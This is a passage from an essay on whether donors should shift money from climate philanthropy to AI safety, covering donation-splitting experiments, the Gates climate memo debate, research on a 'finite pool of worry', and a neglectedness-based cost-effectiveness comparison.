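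These donors had a common measure, which made their choice much easier than one between climate and AI safety. A climate charity can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide it prevents per dollar, though the estimate is often very uncertain. Nobody can give a comparable figure for how much a research grant reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. Comparing the two charities side by side would therefore help a donor less.

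Arguing for effectiveness doesn't seem to be enough either. *Giving Multiplier after 14 months*, a report on a donation website that came out of this research, describes many studies in which brief arguments had little or no effect on most people's attitudes and behaviour. *Many obstacles to effective giving* points out that if people choose ineffective charities because they prefer them, more information would do little to change their minds.

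Donors are more willing to split their donations between charities. *Factors impacting effective altruism* describes earlier experiments by Baron and Szymanska in which people gave some money to a less efficient charity even when a more efficient one was available. Some participants recognised that giving everything to the more efficient charity would do the most good, but still thought it was right to divide the money.

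In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) asked people to name their favourite charity, then showed most of them a short description of Deworm the World, a highly effective programme that treats children for parasitic worms. When people had to choose between the two, only 18% chose Deworm the World. When they could also split the gift equally, most did, and Deworm the World received 76% more in total (summarised in Harvard Gazette, *Nudging donors toward more effective giving*, 2023).

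Suppose that 100 people each had $100 to give. Without the option to split their donations, the effective charity would get about $1,800 and the donors' favourite charities about $8,200. With the option, the effective charity would get about $3,170 and the favourites about $6,830. The favourites would lose roughly a sixth of their money, much less than if most donors switched completely.

In a second study, people found splitting their gifts more appealing when the researchers described the other charity as effective than when they described it as popular or described it neutrally. So people didn't split their gifts only because they liked variety. Effectiveness also mattered to them, as long as they could still support their favourite.

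Caviola and Greene increased gifts to effective charities by a further 55% by offering to add money when donors split their donations. About a third of donors were willing to help pay for this matching, in the laboratory and on the Giving Multiplier website. An AI safety charity could in principle use the same approach by offering to add 10% to any gift that climate donors split between the two causes.

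### Would climate donors behave the same way?

Donors might be less willing to split a gift with an AI safety charity than with a deworming charity. Deworming has a simple purpose and helps children soon, whereas a gift to AI safety may pay for research that fails, or for preventing something that would never have happened. But people who give to climate charities already support work against a long-term global risk, so they may be more open to AI safety than the average donor. The experiments don't show which of these matters more.

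For a rough estimate, suppose the donors behind 1% of individual climate giving, or $60–120 million a year, were offered the chance to split their gifts with an AI safety charity and responded as the participants did to deworming. About 32% of the money, or $19–38 million a year, would go to AI safety. That is 3–7% of what philanthropists gave the field in 2025. The true figure would probably be lower, because many people give by standing order or in response to an appeal, without comparing charities.

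Organisations that offer funds for both causes, such as Founders Pledge, could provide better evidence by following the same donors for several years and checking whether their climate gifts fell after they first gave to the AI safety fund. Counting the donors who use both funds wouldn't be enough to show switching, since they might have added AI safety without giving less to climate. Even if their climate gifts did fall, some donors might have planned to reduce them anyway.

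The results for ordinary donors may also be a poor guide to very rich ones, whose gifts greatly affect the total. The anonymous donor behind the $60 million gift to Founders Pledge's climate fund has given to it repeatedly, so large donors can be loyal to a cause too. But if that donor had chosen AI safety instead, they would have moved more money than all the donors in the calculation above combined.

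## Would campaigning to move climate money help AI safety?

Campaigning to move climate money probably wouldn't help AI safety. An advocate could convince people that climate change gets too much money and still see none of it go to AI safety. A public campaign against climate spending would also annoy people whose help the field could use. Advocates would probably raise more by asking directly for AI safety money, especially from foundations that are choosing new programmes and from donors who haven't settled on a cause.

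### Where would the money go next?

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* considers a similar problem within AI. Some of his readers had defended the economist Daron Acemoglu by suggesting that worry about superintelligent AI uses up concern that could go to nearer problems, such as unemployment. Alexander replied that the money for long-term AI risk comes from funders such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes grants to protect humanity's future), not from a general AI budget. If the fund gave up on AI, it would probably spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Musk would spend his on some other project. Neither would have any reason to spend it on unemployment.

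Alexander did think this kind of criticism makes sense in some cases. He remembered an article arguing that money for research into cures for disabling conditions should pay for social support for disabled people instead. A government agency or charity with a disability budget could make that change, because both uses fall within its purpose. By the same logic, someone who criticises one climate project has a fair chance of moving its money to another, but a much smaller chance of moving it to AI safety.

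The earlier cases fit this well, since the savings went to tax cuts, defence and probably global health. But nobody was campaigning hard for AI safety in any of them, so they show only where climate money goes by default and leave open where a skilful campaign could send it.

In the simple model used earlier, such a campaign would break even if only about 5.5% of the money it moved went to AI safety. Even that may be hard to achieve. The Humanity AI foundations barely reach that share on a generous count, and they had already decided to fund work on AI. Foundations choosing among all causes would presumably give less. The model is too harsh in counting the rest of the money as wasted, since other causes, such as vaccines, also do a lot of good. Still, an AI safety advocate has little reason to run a campaign that mostly funds other causes.

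Alexander assumes that a critic can persuade a funder to stop supporting climate work but doesn't affect what the funder supports next. A good advocate might influence that choice too. But in that case the advocate has persuaded the funder with the argument for AI safety, and attacking climate spending adds little, especially if the funder can afford to support both.

The attack would matter more to a funder that already works on both causes and has a fixed budget. A few funders fit this description, such as ARIA and Schmidt Sciences, and an advocate could talk to their relevant staff privately, without a public campaign.

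### The dispute over Gates's climate memo

Climate scientists and development advocates had a much more public argument about moving climate money in late 2025. It began on 28 October, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, when Bill Gates published a memo titled *Three tough truths about climate*. Gates called climate change a very important problem, but wrote that poverty and disease were bigger problems for most poor people. He thought weak climate projects were taking money and attention from better ones.

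Gates was mainly worried that governments were cutting aid to the world's poorest people, which even at its peak had made up less than 1% of rich countries' budgets. He wrote that the vaccine fund Gavi would have 25% less money for the next five years than for the previous five.

Katharine Hayhoe, chief scientist of the Nature Conservancy, objected to treating climate change as a separate problem. At a briefing transcribed in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), she said Gates pictured a row of buckets for poverty, hunger, disease and so on, with climate change as the last one. She thought it was more like a hole in all the others. If droughts keep ruining harvests, for instance, money spent on fighting hunger achieves less.

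In Skeptical Science's *On the Gates climate memo*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather wrote that Gates "needlessly sets up a conflict" between worthwhile goals. Middle- and high-income countries do most of the world's clean-energy spending, on their own power supplies, grids and vehicles. Hausfather's main objection was that these countries would probably spend any savings on other domestic priorities, not on aid. Alexander makes essentially the same argument about a different pair of causes.

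Axios' *Bill Gates defends contentious climate shift* (2025) reports that Gates stood by his view, telling an audience at Caltech that aid budgets for poorer countries often do have to choose between climate and health. He called this "a numeric game in a world with very finite resources". Trembath went further, writing that in practice the marginal dollar for climate mitigation is a dollar that doesn't go to public health. Kevin Book, an energy analyst quoted in Axios' *How Bill Gates is reframing the climate change debate* (2025), said that scarcity applies to every donor and government, however rich.

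Gates and Hausfather can both be right, because they were mostly talking about different budgets. Two causes can compete directly within one budget but hardly at all across budgets. If an aid ministry has $100 million for a poor country, any money it spends on a solar farm can't go to vaccines. But if the donor government stops subsidising electric cars at home, it probably won't spend the savings on vaccines abroad.

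Hausfather accepts that the poorest countries face real trade-offs, and would give mitigation a lower priority there. Trembath's best examples also come from single budgets, as when governments took climate finance from aid. His broader claim is right about a donor like Gates, who can spend on either cause, but too strong for climate spending as a whole.

Hayhoe's point is about the benefits of climate spending, not who controls it. If cutting emissions also reduces hunger, climate work is worth more than it first appears. But someone with a fixed sum still has to decide how to divide it between cutting emissions and addressing problems like hunger directly.

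AI safety shares far fewer budgets with climate work than global health does, so Gates's argument would be weaker if an AI safety advocate made it.

### Is concern itself limited?

Even if the budgets are separate, climate change might use up public concern that AI safety needs, though the evidence for this is weak. Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the general idea that people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Some early studies supported it, finding that concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008.

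The COVID-19 pandemic provided a better test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into a fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. In the second survey, 55% said climate change was a bigger future threat to the world than COVID-19, and 33% said the opposite.

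People did talk about climate change less during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million tweets from Britain and found that the share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that attention to climate change also fell in the United States, Italy and China as attention to COVID-19 rose, but that people didn't worry about climate change less.

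A serious crisis may even make people more worried about other threats. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly concerned about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who reported relatively little impact. After adjusting for age, gender and region, the people hit hardest had 2.35 times the odds of reporting high rather than low concern. The survey can't show that the war caused this, because nobody had asked the same people before the invasion, and some people may give extreme answers to every question.

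Support for climate policies may be more fragile than worry about climate change. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a European experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate alone.

The closest evidence on AI is about whether attention to one kind of AI risk distracts people from another. Some critics say that talk of AI destroying humanity draws attention away from present harms such as bias and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how likely or serious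 various effects of AI were.

In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings for present harms by 0.18 points. In the second experiment, however, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, didn't reproduce that drop.

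This is fairly good evidence that reading about one AI risk doesn't make people care less about another. But five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. The experiments also don't test whether concern about climate change reduces concern about AI.

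If attention is the only limited resource, an AI safety advocate still gains little from drawing it away from climate change, because it may go to something other than AI safety. In 2020 it went to the COVID-19 pandemic, and next time it might go to a war or an election.

### The likely cost in goodwill

Nobody seems to have measured how climate supporters react when AI safety advocates criticise climate spending, so any estimate of the backlash is a judgement. The reaction to Gates's memo is the nearest thing to evidence. President Trump declared that he had "won the War on the Climate Change Hoax" and that Gates had admitted being wrong. Axios reported that Gates called this "a gigantic misreading" and said his funding for both climate and health was going up. According to Hausfather, some climate advocates dismissed the memo as denial.

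Gates had invested billions in clean energy and still couldn't control how people read a memo that called climate change very important. An AI safety group with no record of climate work would probably find it even harder to control how its message was read. But far fewer people would notice a small group's campaign, so it might do the group little harm and would probably move little money.

The harm would be greatest among people who care about both causes. Staff at the Packard Foundation, for example, might be less willing to renew their support for talks on AI safety if the field's advocates publicly argued that climate work gets too much money.

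Alexander suggests that advocates may have an unspoken agreement to promote their own causes and let funders compare them, which they break only when they think the other cause is worthless. Someone who takes climate change seriously has good reason to keep to this agreement. They can still answer honestly when a donor asks which cause is the better use of their money, because a private answer is very different from a campaign to cut climate budgets.

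### What could an advocate do instead?

Advocates could approach foundations while they are choosing new programmes, and the best time may be years before the old money runs out. MacArthur, for example, began looking for new areas four years before its climate programme was due to end. An advocate who waited for the last climate grants would have missed MacArthur's first choices, although it plans more programmes. Ford hasn't yet published details of its new programmes, so an advocate could still suggest work on international AI agreements for its global cooperation programme.

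The chance of success is low, but the possible gain is large. A 1% chance of winning a $50 million-a-year programme is worth $500,000 a year on average, more than Packard's $300,000 grant in 2025. The 1% is only illustrative, and advocates might have to spend years building relationships before they knew whether the effort was worthwhile.

Donors with no fixed cause are probably a better place to start. They might be entrepreneurs who have just sold a company, or people who have pledged a share of their income without choosing charities. An advocate doesn't have to talk them out of another cause, and no climate group loses a grant it was relying on. Many donors are drawn to a cause by a personal connection, which AI safety can rarely offer, so introducing them to researchers might help more than showing them a funding ratio. Committed climate donors are harder to persuade, and an advocate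 would do better to suggest splitting a gift than switching causes.

Climate and AI safety groups can also work together where their aims overlap, most obviously on data centres. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause construction of new AI data centres until the United States has national safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, presents the bill as a way to slow AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The safeguards would also cover workers, consumers and the environment. The bill was unlikely to pass either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

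In June, more than 520 organisations signed a letter to Congress calling for a national moratorium on very large data centres. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth among the signatories. Transcend Media Service's *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* notes that some of the biggest American environmental groups, including the Sierra Club, did not sign.

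Work on data centres may be the only way for restricted climate money to serve an AI safety aim, but the overlap is narrow. A data centre that runs entirely on solar power might satisfy a climate group without making the AI systems trained there any safer. The opposition to data centres is also fragmented. Spotlight PA (2026) counts more than 800 groups opposing some 1,500 planned data centres, but describes their efforts as a series of separate fights. It also warns that the issue could still become partisan, which would be a problem for AI safety groups that need support from both parties.

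Researchers in the two fields could cooperate with less political risk. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* suggests that climate researchers consider engaging with the AI safety community and adjusting how they train graduate students. The two fields already share a way of thinking about risk. Hausfather argues for cutting emissions partly as a hedge, because a path that seems to lead to 2.7°C of warming could instead lead to 3.7°C or more. People who accept this reasoning about the climate may be more willing than most to accept it about AI, and advocates can seek their support without telling them they have been worrying about the wrong thing.

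## What follows if the decision is only one donor's?

Most people who compare climate change with AI safety only have to decide about their own money. Take a donor who gives $10,000 a year to climate charities and wonders whether to give it to AI safety next year. Tax law, loan contracts and foundation charters prevent much of the world's climate money from being redirected, but none of them binds this donor, who only has to cancel a standing order. The donor's own promises are an exception. If a climate group has hired someone because the donor promised it three years of support, leaving early does harm that the calculations below don't include.

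A $10,000 gift is also too small to noticeably change the total in either field. Using the earlier round figures, it is less than a millionth of the $12 billion in climate philanthropy and about a 60,000th of the $0.6 billion in AI safety philanthropy. The totals matter here only as evidence about what the next $10,000 would achieve. We assume for now that other funders don't react to the gift.

### The break-even point

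The donor wants to know how many times as much good $10,000 would do in AI safety as in climate work. Dividing AI safety's marginal return by that of climate gives:

return on AI safety / return on climate = relative scale × relative tractability × relative funding

Relative scale and relative tractability are AI safety's scale and tractability, as defined earlier, divided by those of climate change. The share of a problem that extra giving would solve can also be the probability of solving all of it, since 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction. Relative funding is instead climate giving divided by AI safety giving, because the same gift goes further in a smaller field.

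If relative funding is 20, the donor should stay with climate only if increasing climate giving by a given percentage would do more than 20 times as much good as increasing AI safety giving by the same percentage. For example, 1% of climate giving is $120 million and 1% of AI safety giving is $6 million, so an extra $120 million for climate would have to do more than 20 times as much good as an extra $6 million for AI safety.

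Two donors who accept the same funding figures can reach opposite answers. Amira thinks an AI catastrophe could end civilisation, so she values solving AI safety three times as highly as solving climate change. She guesses that doubling AI safety giving would solve 1% of that problem, while doubling climate giving would solve 5% of climate change. Ben cares mainly about people who will live through the next few decades, and thinks solving climate change would be twice as good as solving AI safety. He agrees with Amira's climate estimate, but doubts that anyone knows how to control very capable AI systems, so he guesses that doubling AI safety giving would solve 0.1% of the problem. Their numbers are illustrative.

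| | Amira | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Relative scale | 3 | 0.5 |
| Relative tractability | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Relative funding | 20 | 20 |
| Return on AI safety compared with climate | 12 | 0.2 |
| Better use of $10,000 | AI safety | climate |

Amira thinks $10,000 for AI safety does as much good as $120,000 for climate. Ben thinks it does only as much good as $2,000 for climate. Amira would still choose AI safety if the funding gap were only 2 to 1, and Ben would stay with climate unless it were more than 100 to 1. The exact gap therefore hardly matters to either of them, and neither would change their choice if it had fallen to 10 to 1 since 2024.

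A donor who thinks Amira and Ben are equally likely to be right can't simply average their answers, because the result depends on which return is divided by the other. Dividing AI safety's return by climate's gives 12 for Amira and 0.2 for Ben. The average is about 6, which favours AI safety. Dividing climate's return by AI safety's gives 1/12 and 5, and the average of about 2.5 favours climate.

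To avoid this contradiction, the donor has to ask which field they are unsure about. If they are confident about what climate work achieves and unsure only about AI safety, the right average is 6, and even a 7% chance that Amira is right would be enough to favour AI safety. If they are unsure only about climate work, the right average is 2.5. A donor may reasonably distrust a method in which a small chance of a large benefit decides so much, especially when they have guessed the size of the benefit.

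80,000 Hours is cautious about differences of this size. In guidance mostly from 2017, it scores problems on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when the gap is at least four points, or 100-fold, but treats a gap of three points or fewer as closer to a tie. A 20-fold funding gap is worth about 2.6 points, so even if AI safety and climate were equal in scale and tractability, 80,000 Hours would consider the choice fairly close.

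The formula holds whatever the shape of the return curves, as long as the donor estimates tractability for a small increase at today's level of funding. It is much less safe to assume that tractability is the same in both fields and choose the one with less funding. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns don't guarantee a higher marginal return in the more neglected field. Suppose a health programme's first $1 million saved 1,000 lives and its next million would save 900. Another programme has no funding yet, and its first million would save only ten. Both may have diminishing returns, but the next million would still save 90 times as many lives in the programme that already has funding.

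### Estimating what a charity would do

The donor will give to a particular charity rather than a whole field. If they have a good estimate of what that charity would do with another $10,000, they don't need the field's total funding as a proxy. The estimate already includes any effect of crowding, so multiplying it by the funding gap would count neglectedness twice.

Charities within one field can differ in effectiveness as much as the two fields seem to. In *Climate change questions for Johannes Ackva and John Halstead*, Freeman (2021) invited questions for the two climate researchers, and several people asked about the Clean Air Task Force, an American climate policy group. One commenter thought an estimate of $1 per tonne of carbon dioxide was conservative and that $0.20 was possible. A $10,000 donation would prevent 10,000 tonnes at the first price and 50,000 at the second. Ackva, who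 works at Founders Pledge, believed the most effective climate charities were much more than ten times as effective as ones that are easier to explain to donors.

These estimates are old and very uncertain, and Founders Pledge was recommending the Clean Air Task Force at the time. But if they are even roughly right, a donor who supports an ordinary climate charity could gain about as much by switching to another climate charity as by moving to a field with a twentieth of the funding.

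Amira's answer could change once she looks at actual charities, because her 12 to 1 ratio compares typical gifts in the two fields. She might find a climate group that does ten times as much per dollar as a typical climate gift. She might also find that the AI safety groups she most admires have all the money they can use, and that the best one still looking for donors is half as effective as a typical AI safety gift. Her ratio would then fall to 12 × 0.5 / 10, or 0.6, so she should give to the climate group. Ben could switch to AI safety if he found a group there ten times better than a typical one and no climate group better than typical, since his ratio would rise from 0.2 to 2.

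Good estimates are hard to make in either field. 80,000 Hours lists political advocacy and original research among the kinds of work whose cost-effectiveness is extremely difficult to calculate, and donors to climate and AI safety fund a lot of both. When 80,000 Hours assesses a project, it first assumes that the project isn't very effective, then revises that view according to the strength of the evidence. A donor could use the comparison of totals as a similar starting point. A careful estimate by someone who has studied a charity's budget and past work should mostly replace it, but a guess based on the charity's website should change it only a little.

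Someone who has given to climate groups for ten years may know which ones do good work but not know this about AI safety groups. They could give to AI safety through a fund whose staff choose the grants, but then they would have to judge whether the staff choose well.

### Halstead's reply on tractability

On 6 June 2021, in the discussion that Freeman started, John Halstead gave a reason to stay with climate despite the funding gap. He agreed that climate change wasn't neglected, but thought this was "a bit of a weak steer". AI safety was more neglected, but he had "almost no idea how to make progress on this problem", whereas he saw quite a clear path to making a difference on climate. He added that some climate solutions, such as nuclear power and carbon capture, were neglected too. He thought people making high-stakes decisions should work out directly which cause was more cost-effective.

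Halstead's view amounts to giving AI safety a very low tractability in the formula. That was reasonable in 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, AI safety has gained many more projects that a donor can understand and judge, and governments have started to regulate AI systems.

Halstead's career reflects some of this change. He is now Director of Research at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies how to govern AI, according to its staff profile *John Halstead*. He previously led its threat modelling team, which worked on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and people losing control of AI systems. GovAI's recent publications include recommendations on how AI developers should assess and report biological risks under the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when Halstead wrote his reply.

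His move doesn't prove that he now thinks another dollar does more good in AI safety. People change jobs for many reasons, and a skilled researcher may be useful in a field where an extra $10,000 wouldn't be. But he probably wouldn't run a research programme in a field where he still had almost no idea how to make progress.

Part of his doubt remains justified. Nobody has a reliable way to ensure that AI systems much more capable than people will do what people intend, and it is hard to tell which of today's projects will help. AI safety's funding has also grown much faster than climate's, so its advantage from being neglected is smaller. If AI safety has become three times as tractable since 2021 while the funding gap has shrunk to a third, the two changes cancel out. A donor who accepted or rejected Halstead's argument in 2021 should therefore redo the comparison with new figures.

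### When benefits come in lumps

Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that the donor's assumption so far, that a small gift does a small amount of good, is often false. They criticise charity evaluators who work out what the last dollar achieved and expect much the same from the next one, which they call "myopic marginalism". This method works for mosquito nets, because each additional net does about as much good as the one before, but it fails when an effort achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size.

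Their example is a farmer whose field is full of lumps of hardened magma, each too heavy for one person to move but not for two. One worker alone achieves nothing. If the farmer concluded from this that a second worker would achieve nothing either, she would never hire anyone.

Social change can work the same way. Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China, partly because a family that gave it up alone hurt its daughter's chances of marriage. It ended within a generation once a large enough minority stopped. The first families to stop may have been worse off, but the family whose decision made the minority large enough helped to free everyone else. An evaluator who measured the results of the campaign against footbinding just before that point would have judged it a failure.

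Both climate work and AI safety depend partly on such tipping points, like whether a legislature passes a carbon tax or whether governments sign a treaty on dangerous AI systems.

Economists can share the credit in these cases using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the people could have joined. Each of two workers therefore gets credit for half a lump. But the calculation requires knowing how many people the job takes. The farmer knows she needs two, but nobody knows in advance how many families must abandon a custom or how much money a campaign needs to win.

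Côté and Steuwer also warn against treating a failure to measure benefits as evidence that there aren't any. A donor would make this mistake if they chose a climate charity because it could report tonnes of carbon dioxide, and rejected an AI safety group only because it had nothing similar to count. Côté and Steuwer conclude that donors may support either charities with steady, measurable benefits or charities that aim for large, uncertain changes. They suggest ways to choose among the latter, such as looking for groups that are well organised, open about their work and good at meeting their own goals.

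### The reply from expected value

The earlier reply about all-or-nothing solutions to AI safety also applies to a single gift. A donor who doesn't know how much money is needed can judge a gift by its average result, weighting each possible result by its probability. Suppose a campaign will win a new law if it raises enough money, and the donor thinks the amount needed is equally likely to be anything up to $10 million. A gift of $10,000 covers a thousandth of that range, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference. The gift will almost certainly change nothing, but if the law would do $50 million worth of good, the gift is worth $50,000 on average.

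Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* defends a well-known version of this argument by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Buying one chicken probably doesn't affect how many chickens farms raise. But if every thousandth purchase makes farms raise another thousand, each purchase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a thousand chickens, an average of one per purchase.

This reply works best when the donor has little idea how far away the tipping point is. Hedden discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Mark Budolfson, about a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. Someone who knows this can be practically certain that buying one more shirt won't affect production. Hedden accepts that such knowledge can defeat the argument, but thinks people rarely have it about something as complicated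 as the global meat market. They have it more often about elections, where polls can show that the result won't be close.

Donors sometimes have this kind of knowledge about charities. If an AI safety group needs $2 million to start a project, has raised $100,000 and expects no other donors, a $10,000 gift will almost certainly achieve nothing. If the group is $5,000 short, the same gift could make the whole project possible. The donor should ask how much a project needs and what happens to the money if the group doesn't raise enough.

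Côté and Steuwer might also object that the donor has no good reason to treat every amount up to $10 million as equally likely. They think a rational person may avoid options whose probabilities are so unclear, but doesn't have to. If so, two donors with the same information could reasonably choose differently. They add that if everyone avoids such options in every decision, causes with hard-to-measure benefits will always lose out.

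The objection applies most strongly to donors who rely on past results. It isn't a general reason to prefer climate to AI safety, since both fields include steady work and all-or-nothing campaigns. For most $10,000 gifts, the donor won't know where the tipping point is, and expected value is a good enough guide.

The decision is harder when a project needs several donors at once. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi describes two people who can each support a modest project or an ambitious one. Together they do 1 unit of good if both choose the modest project and 2 units if both choose the ambitious one. If they choose different projects, they do only 0.6, because the ambitious project fails without support from both. Each person should choose the modest project if they expect the other to, so the pair may do half as much good as they could.

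Broi points out that real donors can talk to each other, and that contacting others is one of the options open to a donor. Donors who always look for the easiest gains may not think of it. A donor with $10,000 could promise the money on condition that others join in, or give through a fund large enough to pay for the whole project.

### Where the marginal answer stops applying

In the logarithmic model used earlier, a very large gift lowers the marginal return, so two donors with the same beliefs should sometimes divide their money differently. Suppose both believe that a given proportional increase in climate giving does ten times as much good as the same proportional increase in AI safety giving. With climate giving 20 times larger, a dollar then does twice as much good in AI safety. A donor with $10,000 should give all of it to AI safety. A donor with $1 billion should give about $636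 million to AI safety and $364 million to climate, because at that point the next dollar would do equal good in either field.

Someone who advises many donors is in a similar position to a very large donor. If 5,000 people each follow an adviser's recommendation with $10,000, they move $50 million. A charity that can use another $2 million would have enough after the first 200 gifts. The adviser therefore needs a longer list of charities, and should update it as they reach their funding limits. 80,000 Hours advises groups working across several problems to consider what each member is better placed to do than the others. An adviser could apply this by directing donors who know climate policy well to neglected climate groups and the rest to AI safety.

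A public argument that everyone should give to the more neglected cause has the same problem on a larger scale. It needs a stopping point, such as the even split of $6.3 billion each that the logarithmic model gave for two fields with equal scale and tractability. In practice, few donors switch causes, and a writer who persuaded a few hundred people to move $10,000 each would move only a few million dollars.

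One donor can leave climate work if their $10,000 would do more good elsewhere, even though some donors may feel this is wrong because it would be a disaster if everyone did it. As Hedden notes, it would also be a disaster if nobody produced food, yet most people can take other jobs because enough farmers remain. If so many other donors left that climate groups began to lose their best projects, the return on climate giving would rise, and the donor might have good reason to go back.

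## Which spending should the donor count?

Amira and Ben, the two imaginary donors, both assumed that climate gets 20 times as much money as AI safety. That is roughly true of philanthropy. But Climate Policy Initiative (2026) puts all climate finance at more than $2 trillion in 2024, about 3,300 times the $0.6 billion of AI safety grants. If Amira used this ratio and changed nothing else in her calculation, AI safety would look 2,000 times as good as climate instead of 12 times. Ben, who preferred climate, would now find AI safety 33 times as good.

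Neither of them should do this, because the spending and the results have to refer to the same work. They had guessed what doubling climate *giving* would achieve. That would cost $12 billion, whereas doubling all climate finance would cost another $2 trillion. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to mistakes in back-of-the-envelope calculations of importance, tractability and neglectedness, warns against such mismatches.

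A donor who has no such guess can only use spending as a rough sign of how crowded each field is, and has to decide whose spending to include. A sensible rule is to count another funder's dollar to the extent that it does what the donor's own gift would have done.

### Ackva and Grilo on nuclear war and AI

Johannes Ackva, the Founders Pledge climate researcher, and Vasco Grilo argued about this in an online discussion of nuclear war and AI. Grilo had estimated that the world spent about $4 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk and $80 million on AI safety research, a ratio of about 50 to 1. He derived the $4 billion from 80,000 Hours' guess that spending from all sources, including governments, was $1–10 billion. Grilo later added the AI companies' own safety work, which raised the AI figure to $114 million and lowered the ratio to 35 to 1.

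Ackva objected that philanthropic, private and government dollars are not interchangeable, because each kind of funder can do things the others can't. Governments spend a lot on nuclear risk, but civil society groups get hardly any money, so he expected another donation to do a lot of good. He also called the $1–10 billion figure a wild guess. An equally generous count for AI, including the officials who regulate technology, might also reach billions.

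The 50-to-1 gap between spending on nuclear risk and on AI safety almost disappears if the donor leaves out government spending. 80,000 Hours put philanthropic spending on nuclear risk at $57–190 million in 2021, which is close to Grilo's original figure of $80 million for AI safety.

Grilo replied that every source should count, though he agreed that imperfect fungibility makes the true difference smaller than the totals suggest. He argued that, other things equal, a problem short of every kind of money should come before one short only of donations. He added that anyone who counts only one source of money should also count only the part of the problem that source can solve. He also doubted that work must have high returns just because nobody has done it, since funders may have had good reasons to pass it over. He thought governments would fund donors' projects if they were so valuable.

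Ackva considered this last point the crux. He thought that in a field with large public budgets, much of the best philanthropic work is challenging, advising or lobbying the government, which the government can't pay for itself. He could therefore imagine becoming more interested in a field as its public funding grew.

Ackva's argument is strong for advocacy but weak for work that governments do pay for, such as basic research. Grilo's rule is a reasonable starting point for a donor who knows nothing about what the money buys. A donor following it would treat the $2 trillion, at some discount, as a reason not to give more to climate, and would choose AI safety if the problems were otherwise alike. On Ackva's view, most of the $2 trillion is irrelevant, and the donor should ask how much money goes to improving how the world spends it.

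### When public money lowers the return, and when it raises it

Suppose donors spend $10 million a year insulating poor families' homes, starting with the coldest. The government then adds $90 million a year for the same purpose, which raises the total tenfold. In the logarithmic model, a $10,000 gift now does as much good as $1,000 did before. The donor should count all of the public money, because it pays for work that donations would otherwise have funded.

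Suppose the government has a $1 billion programme for low-carbon steel and cement, and donors give $1 million to a policy group that studies which projects the programme should support. If the group has a 5% chance of making the programme 10% more effective, its work is worth $5 million of public spending on average, or five times its budget. If the programme grew to $3 billion and the group's chances stayed the same, its work would be worth 15 times its budget, so in this case more public money raises the return on a donation.

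The group's chance of success might fall as the programme grows, because a bigger programme attracts more lobbyists. If it fell to 1%, the group's work would be worth $3 million, less than before the programme grew. A donor to a policy group should therefore count the funding of other groups doing similar work. The five-to-one figure is also an average, so the next $10,000 would achieve less if the group had already done its most useful research.

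Much public climate money probably pays for things like railways and power lines, which donors would never have bought and can't easily influence. The table shows how the funding gap changes with the share of the $750 billion in public climate money that replaces donations. It excludes private investment and any public spending on AI safety.

| Share of public climate money that replaces donations | Climate money to count | Ratio to AI safety giving |
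|---|---|---|
| None | $12 billion | 20 |
| 1% | $19.5 billion | 33 |
| 10% | $87 billion | 145 |
| All | $762 billion | 1,270 |

Nobody seems to have measured this share. It is probably small, because state-owned banks and companies supply so much of the money, but even 1% makes a noticeable difference. The share also affects estimates of how the return on a climate gift has changed over time. The Policy Center for the New South reports that public climate finance grew from about $154 billion in 2013 to $659 billion in 2023. The return would have fallen by more than three quarters if all of that money had replaced donations, but it may have risen if donors mainly influence how governments spend it.

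### How much public money can donors steer?

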